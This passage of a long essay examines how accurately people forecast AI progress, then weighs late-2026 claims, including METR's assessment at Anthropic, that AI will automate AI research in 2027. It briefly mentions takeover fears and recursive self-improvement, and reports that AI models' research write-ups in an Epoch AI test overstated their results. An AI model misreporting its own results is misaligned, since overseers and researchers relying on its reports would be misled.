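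Experts were also overconfident. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that when they were 90% confident, the event happened about 70% of the time. He also says that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, an analysis of records from two forecasting websites, similarly found that users tended to overestimate the chance that things would happen. So a 90% prediction for next year deserves less than 90% confidence, even from someone who has never missed. Tetlock's figure comes from politics, though, where trends are much less regular than AI benchmark scores have been.

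In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many small ideas and doubt them all. He used Bayes' rule to calculate how much each expert should have changed their view after an outcome, then compared that with how much they did. LeCompte reports that when the experts had been wrong, foxes made 59% of the change the rule called for and hedgehogs made 19%, with some hedgehogs becoming surer of their original view. When they had been right, hedgehogs made 80% of the change and foxes 60%.

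The effect of those percentages accumulates over a career. Suppose a hit should raise a hedgehog's confidence in her theory from 50% to 60%, and an equally informative miss should then return it to 50%. If she moves 80% of the way up, she reaches 58%, and if she then moves 19% of the way down, she ends at 56%. She is more confident than before, even though the two results should have cancelled out. Speakers like this will keep naming dates, and their continued confidence after a miss is poor evidence that they have a good reason for it.

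LeCompte lists seven defences that Tetlock's experts used for failed forecasts. One was that the forecast was right but the timing was off, which is what "met late" means. This is sometimes true. Claude did go on to write 90% of Anthropic's code, and AI did solve a Millennium Prize problem eight months after Aidan McLaughlin's deadline. But Collins notes that many of the experts called their own failures near misses, while almost none offered rivals the same excuse. Someone who gives credit to an optimist whose date was a year too early should be willing to give it to a sceptic whose date was a year too late. When Tetlock gave partial credit for near misses, the hedgehogs drew level with the foxes only if the credit was implausibly large.

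The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the foxes' average, and it beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors were in opposite directions and cancelled out. The heads of AI companies mostly err in the same direction, so averaging their predicted dates would remove much less of the error.

### When a later date is not a mistake

A forecaster can push her date back without having made any error. If she is certain that an event will happen between 2025 and 2029 and thinks all five years equally likely, she gives each year a 20% chance. If 2025 then passes without the event, the chance for each remaining year rises to 25%, and her median moves back six months, from the middle of 2027 to the end of 2027.

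Few people are certain that an event will happen within five years. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied the more usual case with a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that it is in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely, and somebody opens them one at a time. In general, if the chance that the letter is in the desk is *L* and there are *n* drawers, then after *i* empty ones the chance for the next drawer is

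*L* / (*n* − *iL*),

and the chance that the letter is in the desk at all is (*n* − *i*) times as much. The first drawer has a 10% chance. After four empty drawers the fifth has a 17% chance, but the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 67%. After seven, both stand at 33%.

A forecaster can be in the same position about AI. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to AI first surpassing humans in each year from 2025 to 2029, and 50% to it happening later or never. If 2025 passes without it, her probability for 2026 rises to 11%, while her probability that it happens by the end of 2029 falls from 50% to 44%. She has become more sceptical about the decade even though 2026 now looks more likely to her than it did.

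A miss should count much more against people who stay equally sure. Suppose a speaker is 90% sure of 2025, misses, and is then 90% sure of 2026. If he has no new evidence, he must have started with 90% on 2025, 9% on 2026 and only 1% on everything after that. If 2026 passes too, an outcome he gave a 1% chance has happened, and he can't reasonably become 90% sure of 2027. It would be more natural to put 90% on 2025 and spread the other 10% evenly over the next five years. After a miss, each of those years would have a 20% chance. Unless new evidence justifies the confidence, a speaker should usually sound much less certain the second time, as Victor Taelin did when he moved his date for AGI by a year.

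### The date that stays three years away

A consistent belief can lead a forecaster to give a date that is always three years away, even though she seems never to learn. If an event has the same chance of happening every year, the expected wait never changes, just as someone trying to roll a six should expect to need the same number of further throws however many she has already made. For even odds within three years, the yearly chance must be about 21%, because 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is roughly a half.

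A forecaster can't keep the same yearly estimate for ever. If the chance is 21% a year, the probability of ten years passing without the predicted event is 0.794¹⁰, or about 10%, which is low enough to suggest that the estimate was wrong.

Suppose a forecaster began with even odds that the yearly chance of AI surpassing humans was 21% or 5%, which put her median date almost six years away. The probability of ten years passing without this happening is 10% if the yearly chance is 21%, and 60% if it is 5%. After ten such years, if nothing else has changed, she should think the 21% figure only 14% likely. Her median date is then about 11 years away, which is 15 years later than her original date.

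The same calculation applies to Musk's promises of self-driving cars, which he always said were about two years away. If he meant a 50% chance within two years, the probability of the seven years from 2015 to 2022 passing without them was about 9%. If he meant he was fairly sure, the probability was far lower.

Dice are a poor comparison for AI because nothing builds up between throws, whereas AI systems improve every year and forecasters measure the improvement. Someone who believes that AI is advancing steadily toward a fixed goal should expect the wait to shrink. If they keep predicting a three-year wait, either progress has been slower than they thought or the goal has moved further away, and they should be able to say which.

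A useful check is to track a forecaster's probability that the event will happen by a fixed date, such as the end of 2029. She should not expect it to rise or fall on average. The forecaster who began at 50% had a 10% chance of seeing the event in 2025, which would have raised her probability to 100%, and a 90% chance of not seeing it, which would have lowered her probability to about 44%. The weighted average of those is 50%, where she started. If she expects a lower probability next year whatever happens, she should lower it now.

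A careful forecaster's probability will normally move up and down, within limits. One reader, commenting on *Predictable updating about AI risk*, worked out those limits for swings between 20% and 30%. A belief at 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of ever reaching 30%, and a belief at 30% has at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%. The chance of one round trip is therefore at most 58%, and the chance of ten is less than half a percent.

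Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* has moved his forecast in both directions. His median for AGI stayed at 2027 for two years, so the wait shrank from roughly four and a half years to two and a half. By January 2026 he had moved his median later, and the wait was back to almost five years. He moved his dates earlier again in April, in an update that the AI Futures Project subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

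### How late do claims come true?

A listener who expects a claim to come true late can use the delay ratio to estimate roughly how late. The ratio is 1 to 3 under Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders, and about 1.3 to 1.5 (1 / 0.75 to 1 / 0.65) at the pace that Lifland and Kokotajlo measured for *AI 2027*. On those figures, an event predicted for a year from now would happen one to three years from now.

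Ratios like these are probably too low if they come only from claims that have come true. Suppose ten people each predict that something will happen within a year, and the ten events actually take 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 years. After three years, five of the claims have come true, with an average ratio of 2. The average for all ten will be 4.3, but the five slower events haven't happened yet, so they are left out. A better summary at that point would count all ten claims and report that half came true within three times the time allowed.

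The real claims have the same problem.

| Claim | Time allowed | Time taken | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer is chess champion | 10 years | 39 years | 3.9 |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of Anthropic's merged code | 6 months | 14–19 months | 2.3–3.2 |
| McLaughlin, 2024: AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | 12–16 months | 20–24 months | 1.5–1.7 |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 20 years | 66 years so far | 3.3 and rising |
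| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of all code | 6 months | 21 months so far | 3.5 and rising |
| Musk, 2020: AI "vastly smarter than humans" | 5 years | Over 6 years so far | 1.3 and rising |

The three fulfilled claims took, on average, just under 3 times as long as predicted. Two of the unfulfilled claims have already passed that ratio, and their final ratios are unknown. Six hand-picked claims can't give a reliable average, but they do show that counting only fulfilled claims makes delays look shorter than they are. This may also partly explain Todd's upper limit. He reviewed 18 months of progress, so a six-month claim made at the start of that period could not have come true with a ratio above 3 by the time he wrote.

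The *AI 2027* figure is less exposed because Lifland and Kokotajlo measured partial progress, so a benchmark that had moved only half as far as predicted still counted.

The same selection makes cautious forecasters look worse than they are. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of a 30-year earthquake forecast for California made in 2008. In 2019 a large earthquake struck an area where the forecasters had put the chance of one below 10%. Anyone who looks only at earthquakes that have happened will think the forecasters underestimated the risk. The areas without a large earthquake can't be scored until the forecast period ends in 2038.

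Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the true probability of each. Her forecasts still looked too low at every check made before the last deadline had passed. He then took 2,018 settled questions from Metaculus and found 35 whose deadlines had not yet passed. Including those 35 questions (1.7%) made events seem 1.47 percentage points more frequent, given the forecasts. He recommends leaving out any forecast whose deadline has not arrived, even if the answer is already known.

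Charles Dillon, a volunteer at the research group Rethink Priorities, concluded that Metaculus forecasters had, if anything, expected too much of AI, though he put little weight on this because there were so few cases. His *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers 41 questions about when something would happen. Forecasters had thought five of the events at least 75% likely to happen by the time of his analysis, but only two of the five had. The settled questions alone would suggest that forecasters had underestimated AI, since six of the seven were settled earlier than forecast.

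Some of the sceptics' very low ratios in mathematics partly reflect this selection effect. The researchers who expected an AI to solve a Millennium-type problem around 2054 made other long-range forecasts that can't yet have proved too early. But selection doesn't adequately explain the size of their error on the Millennium-type problem.

### Crying wolf

In the fable, a boy raises false alarms about a wolf until the villagers stop listening, and then the wolf comes. The villagers were right to stop trusting him but wrong to conclude that there was no wolf, because they had lost only one source of information about wolves.

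Scott Alexander makes this point on Astral Codex Ten with a story about a doctor whose patient is taking an untested drug. She warns him that 100 mg may be unsafe, and he is fine. She says the same about 250 mg and 500 mg, he laughs at her, and then he takes 1,000 mg and dies. She was never wrong, because she had said only that each dose might be dangerous, and some dose had to be. Alexander argues that AI is similar, since it would be surprising if it never became powerful, and the chance goes up as it improves.

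A missed date is no reason to put the chance of the event at zero. When a pundit says that an ageing dictator will die this year and the dictator survives, listeners should go back to the actuarial table, which gives the chance of death at each age and may well show a higher risk than the year before. Likewise, a listener who had put a 15% chance on some AI milestone next year, and let a confident executive talk her up to 40%, should return to about 15% when she stops believing him. If benchmark results have improved in the meantime, she may end up at 25%.

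The doctor's defence only covers people who say "might", so it doesn't help people like David Patterson, who give a date with near certainty. Someone who gives a 2% chance every year loses little trust when nothing happens, but she also tells her listeners little.

Sometimes a miss counts against more than the speaker. If several forecasters extend the same trend and all miss by a year, the most likely cause is the trend, and a listener who was relying on it should move her own date too. A miss by someone who reasoned from different evidence matters much less. Muehlhauser discussed the common view that past hype about AI should make people discount today's forecasts. Simon's error in 1960 is a fair reminder that clever insiders can be badly wrong, but he had no benchmark scores or revenue figures to go on, so his error is weak evidence against a forecast based on them.

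Discounting predictions because of who makes them can also go too far. In 2021 Eli Lifland, the *AI 2027* co-author, put his median for AGI at about 2060. He recalls in the AI Futures Project's list that he was using the rule of thumb that people who work on AI and its safety are biased toward early dates, or join the field because they already believe in them. A year later he wrote that he had "badly underestimated progress" on two benchmarks, and moved his median to about 2050. It was 2038 by January 2024 and 2031 by April 2025. That November he moved it later, to 2035, which was still about 25 years earlier than his 2021 estimate.

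## How much weight do the claims of a takeoff in 2027 deserve?

A year after Eli Lifland pushed his median date for AGI out to 2035, he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027. Their forecast, published on November 10, 2026, had a title that ended "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a very fast takeoff, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. Other people and companies made claims about 2027 in the same weeks, and some are much easier to check than others.

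### The claims

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The nearer one is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. All the authors think SAR will likely arrive in 2027. The other is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could therefore do all office work. The authors put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Since TED-AI would also beat experts at AI research, an author who gives it 65% must give SAR at least 65%.

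The SAR milestone compares AI working alone with people working alone. A company could reach it and keep hiring researchers, because people working with AI might still do better than AI by itself. Mass layoffs at AI companies may therefore be a poor test of the forecast.

The State of AI Report still does not define its forecast of "AGI 2027". The same list includes a more precise forecast that an AI agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks after a month of working for customers, without any change to its underlying model.

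Anthropic's claim concerns a threshold in its safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automated research, rather than extra computing power, is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Outsiders can't check what a company expects, so this claim is closer to an undated forecast than to a measurement.

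Paul Christiano, who put the chance of an AI winning olympiad gold at less than 8%, has also become much more worried. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now sees a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months. Because he says "potential", he won't be proved wrong if no takeover has happened by the end of November 2027.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most of the excitement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's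 models.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's best models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) puts the yearly gain at about 15 points before that month and about 29 since. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

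The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests were analyzed. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer, and gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The cause of the current acceleration matters a good deal. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. If progress is now 1.4 times as fast as before, AI alone would account for a speedup of about 1.3 times. That would not have been very surprising to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself). Mowshowitz also notes that someone who looked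 only at released models could argue that the pace jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise did not change. The steady acceleration appears only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power a company uses to train its models, did not explain the change. It thought causes other than AI had played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

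Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is a guess by people who saw that evidence, and they called it very uncertain.

There is some reason to trust METR because it was willing to embarrass its host, Anthropic. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and the company thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's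 Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In August, Anthropic sounded surer in public than in private that the speed-up was still below two, which is unlike the usual story of executives who exaggerate. The company has a commercial reason to make its progress sound fast. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the listing documents as saying that Anthropic plans to "close the loop" so that its AI improves itself, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

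### From twice as fast to a date

METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled covers every cause of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues estimated AI's contribution alone, at 1.7 times the historical pace. Attributing 80% of the doubling to AI gives roughly that figure if the contributions are multiplied (2^0.8 is 1.74), and 1.8 if they are added. The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters far more than this choice. Multiplying gives about 1.2 for AI's contribution if the true acceleration is 1.3, and about 2.4 if it is 3.

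The group estimates that a multiplier of 1.7 puts AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario's multiplier of 3 for January 2027 applied only to progress on training methods, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.7, which applies to progress overall, including the part that comes from buying more chips.

The group had not expected this. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. He put the chance of SAR arriving before 2029 at 50%. Lifland and colleagues recorded in August that Brendan Halstead's median date for the Automated Coder alone was January 2029. When an outcome with a forecast probability of 4% occurs, the cause may be bad luck, a faulty model or a faulty measurement. The group accepted METR's number and looked for the fault in its own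 model, but reached no strong conclusion about where it was.

The group then used the same model to make one of its new forecasts. It ran many simulated futures, kept only those that matched METR's estimate, and found that in half of them SAR arrived by February 2027. This procedure is shaky because the remaining runs had very low probability under the model, so the date depends on the least tested part of the model. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the "research taste" of a median human researcher in September 2026, meaning the same skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. When the group also required the runs to have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

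The simpler methods are easier to follow because each extends a single trend. The table also shows how each date changes if SAR takes longer than predicted. The factor of 1.4 is the middle of the range for *AI 2027* (1.3 to 1.5), and 3 is the upper end of Benjamin Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders.

| What the method extends | Date for SAR | At 1.4 times the wait | At 3 times the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
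| The group's model, keeping runs that match METR | February 2027 | March 2027 | August 2027 |
| Research taste, at the recent pace | July or September 2027 | October 2027 or January 2028 | November 2028 or May 2029 |
| AI's speed-up of research per point on the index | July or December 2027 | October 2027 or May 2028 | November 2028 or February 2030 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 | About April 2028 | About November 2029 |
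| Staff reports of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |

A sixth method, a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can drive a takeoff without more chips.

Six of the seven dates in the second column fall in 2027, but only three do after applying the delay factor of 1.4. The normal lateness of such forecasts would therefore reduce "likely in 2027" to less than even odds. It isn't obvious that one should apply the delay, because the factor comes mainly from predictions about 2025, and the group's latest error was to expect too little progress. The methods also confirm each other less than they appear to, because nearly all the data come from one company.

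### Are researchers really working ten times as fast?

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains that progress comes from both better training methods and more computing power, so methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. (That range fits a company whose methods normally supply half to two-thirds of its progress.) Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the output of new methods grows only with the square root of labour. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that methods improve two to three times as fast, which requires labour to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.

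Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra thinks that after several months of fast progress, AI may need to make researchers about ten times as fast just to keep up the pace, as if each of them lived through ten days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would get in each other's way.

Anthropic's staff have reported a similar speed-up in informal Slack polls, which they answered by clicking an emoji. The reported figure reached 12x in October. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good.

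Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the number is absurd. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, but changed his mind over the following weeks. If AI made researchers even seven times as fast, he argues, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. The arithmetic works if research output grows with the square root of headcount, because a sevenfold speedup is then worth 49 times the staff, and 48 out of 49 is 98%.

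OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using the best AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By the same square-root rule, losing 40% of the staff corresponds to a factor of 1/√0.6, or about 1.3. In Tadepalli's model, that makes overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast, far short of 1.7. He expects the true effect to be only somewhat higher.

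The comparison is a little unfair to METR. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and was a capable research assistant, so the OpenAI question leaves out whatever that model contributed. OpenAI's researchers also work for a different company. Still, 1.3 and 12 are very far apart, and there are good reasons to distrust the larger figure. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers from people about their own speed. Tadepalli suspects that the unit matters too, because a person who would say "12 times" might not say "1,100% more productive".

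He proposes another cause, faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done would have good reason to give them more computing power. If experiment compute had grown to twice its usual level, he calculates, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with everything else unchanged. This is a real objection, but by his own number it explains less than a third of a doubling in the pace of progress (on a multiplicative scale) and leaves a factor of about 1.6 for AI and everything else. Experiment compute would have to have grown even more to matter as much as he thinks.

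His other evidence is that Google DeepMind has caught up in public rankings during 2026. If Anthropic's AI were greatly speeding up Anthropic, its rivals should be falling behind. But DeepMind may be getting a similar boost from its own models, and outsiders can't compare the companies' unreleased models.

### Can AI do the research by itself?

When AI speeds up research, people still decide what to try. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would have to make those decisions itself, and the evidence on whether AI can do that is mixed.

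In October, Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol got 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 got 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results provide little evidence about whether models can invent such a method.

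The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Human researchers can catch this, but a company that relied on AI alone would base its next experiments on such write-ups.

Kirgis and colleagues had found something similar in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions is a tiny sample, but the result fits Epoch AI's test, where doing the work was easier for AI than reaching a worthwhile conclusion.

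The strongest evidence on the other side is *TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October. They had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, the model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power. The best models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best model that December was only about a quarter as efficient as the best expert, so AI went from clearly worse than the best expert to clearly better in ten months.

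The studies measured different skills. *TasteVal* gave the model a problem and tested how well it used its experiments. Epoch AI's study required models to come up with an idea good enough to compete with published work. Human researchers do both, and they also decide which problems deserve a year of their company's time. None of the three studies measured that last skill.

Even if SAR arrives, TED-AI may not follow quickly. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research, while many people who forecast later dates expect AI to get stuck elsewhere, for instance on collecting data about work outside AI labs. METR's findings give those people no reason to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which in April and May typically put AGI at about 2050, could accept SAR in 2027 and keep its date if it believed in a very long gap between automating AI research and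 automating other mental work. That would be hard to defend, because automated researchers who needed no pay or sleep would presumably work on closing the gap. The panel has also badly underestimated AI in mathematics, and it gave its date half a year before METR's report. Its forecast of 2050 therefore deserves less weight than one from that many experts normally would.

### How these claims compare with the earlier ones

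Elon Musk has never published a model behind his dates. Lifland and colleagues define both milestones, give probabilities for TED-AI, state their main condition, and list every method with its result. They also volunteered that their previous forecast had given a probability of under 4% to what METR found, a more precise admission of error than any company head in this record has made.

Some of the usual reasons that predictions miss their dates apply less to the 2027 takeoff claims than they did to predictions about office jobs. An AI company can use its own models for research as soon as it has trained them, without persuading hospitals or law firms to reorganise. The forecasters also don't sell AI, so they aren't promoting a product of their own.

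The case for a takeoff in 2027 has other weaknesses. The trend is about a year old, and METR thinks that AI drove only part of it at the start. The index covers well-specified tasks, where AI has always looked best. SAR requires AI to match all of a research team's work, including the hardest parts, and claims about "all" of something have a poor record. The group's ranges were too narrow in August and may be again. The group also wrote that it wanted to publish quickly because of the urgency, and that its modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change its main conclusions.

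People who see only the title's claim that the explosion "will happen in 2027 after all" will take it for a firm prediction, as many did with *AI 2027*. The paper's own estimates leave up to a 65% chance that TED-AI won't exist by the end of 2027.

Mowshowitz, who expects fast progress, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under", and would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. His 2027 estimate seems about right, or slightly high. Reading the group's "likely" as 60% and averaging it with a sceptic's 10% gives 35%. TED-AI in 2027 has to be less likely than that, since it needs SAR first and then a quick step that nobody has observed. These probabilities are far higher than a list of missed dates would suggest, and higher than a careful forecaster would have given recently. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting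 AGI by early 2027?* put about 6% on Anthropic's own "powerful AI" forecast.

Nobody can assign a probability to "AGI 2027" without first defining it. Marcus predicts in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that AGI won't come in 2026 "(or 7)". By his own count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions about 2025 were right. He has always used a demanding definition of AGI, so he and the State of AI Report could both claim next December to have been right.

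### What to watch for in 2027

Nobody needs to wait until the end of the year to learn something. Several of the trends imply particular numbers on the way.

| When | What to check | Would support a 2027 takeoff | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | Gain by Anthropic's best models on its index since November | 15 points or more | 7 or 8 points, the pace before October 2025 |
| Mid-2027 | Who leads Anthropic's research tasks, on the company's own chart | Mostly Claude | Mostly people |
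| July 2027 | Best model's efficiency on *TasteVal*, against the best human attempt | About 18 times | Still two or three times |
| Any time | A repeat of Epoch AI's test, with a method the model has never seen | The model matches the human gain and reports it accurately | Gains well below the human method's |
| Any time | OpenAI's question about what researchers would give up | Nearly all of the team | Still about 40% |
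| End of 2027 | SAR, by the AI Futures Project's definition | A leading company would choose AI alone over the best people without AI | No company would |

The mid-2027 row comes from Todd, who extended Anthropic's chart and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by then and do nearly all of it by the end of the year. The figure for *TasteVal* assumes three more doublings from 2.3. A steady gain of 15 points in the first row would only show that the fast pace had held. A takeoff needs the pace to keep rising, so the gain would have to exceed 15 points to support the forecasts.

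If there is no SAR by June, the version of the model that gave a date of February will look bad, but the method that extends staff reports will be unaffected, since it always gave mid-2028. Someone who quotes only whichever date has not yet passed will be able to say throughout 2027 that the forecast is on track. It would be better to write down now which method one believes.

Some of the checks depend on companies publishing numbers they have so far published only when it suited them. The public tests are also running out. METR reported on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that the abilities of public models most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

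A deliberate slowdown would make scoring even harder. The SAR forecast applies only if companies and governments don't slow development substantially, and Anthropic has already delayed one training run. If SAR hasn't arrived by December 2027 and there have been three or four such delays, the forecasters could fairly blame them, but they could also use them to excuse a forecast that was wrong anyway. Agreeing beforehand how many months of delay count as substantial would make it possible to tell the difference.
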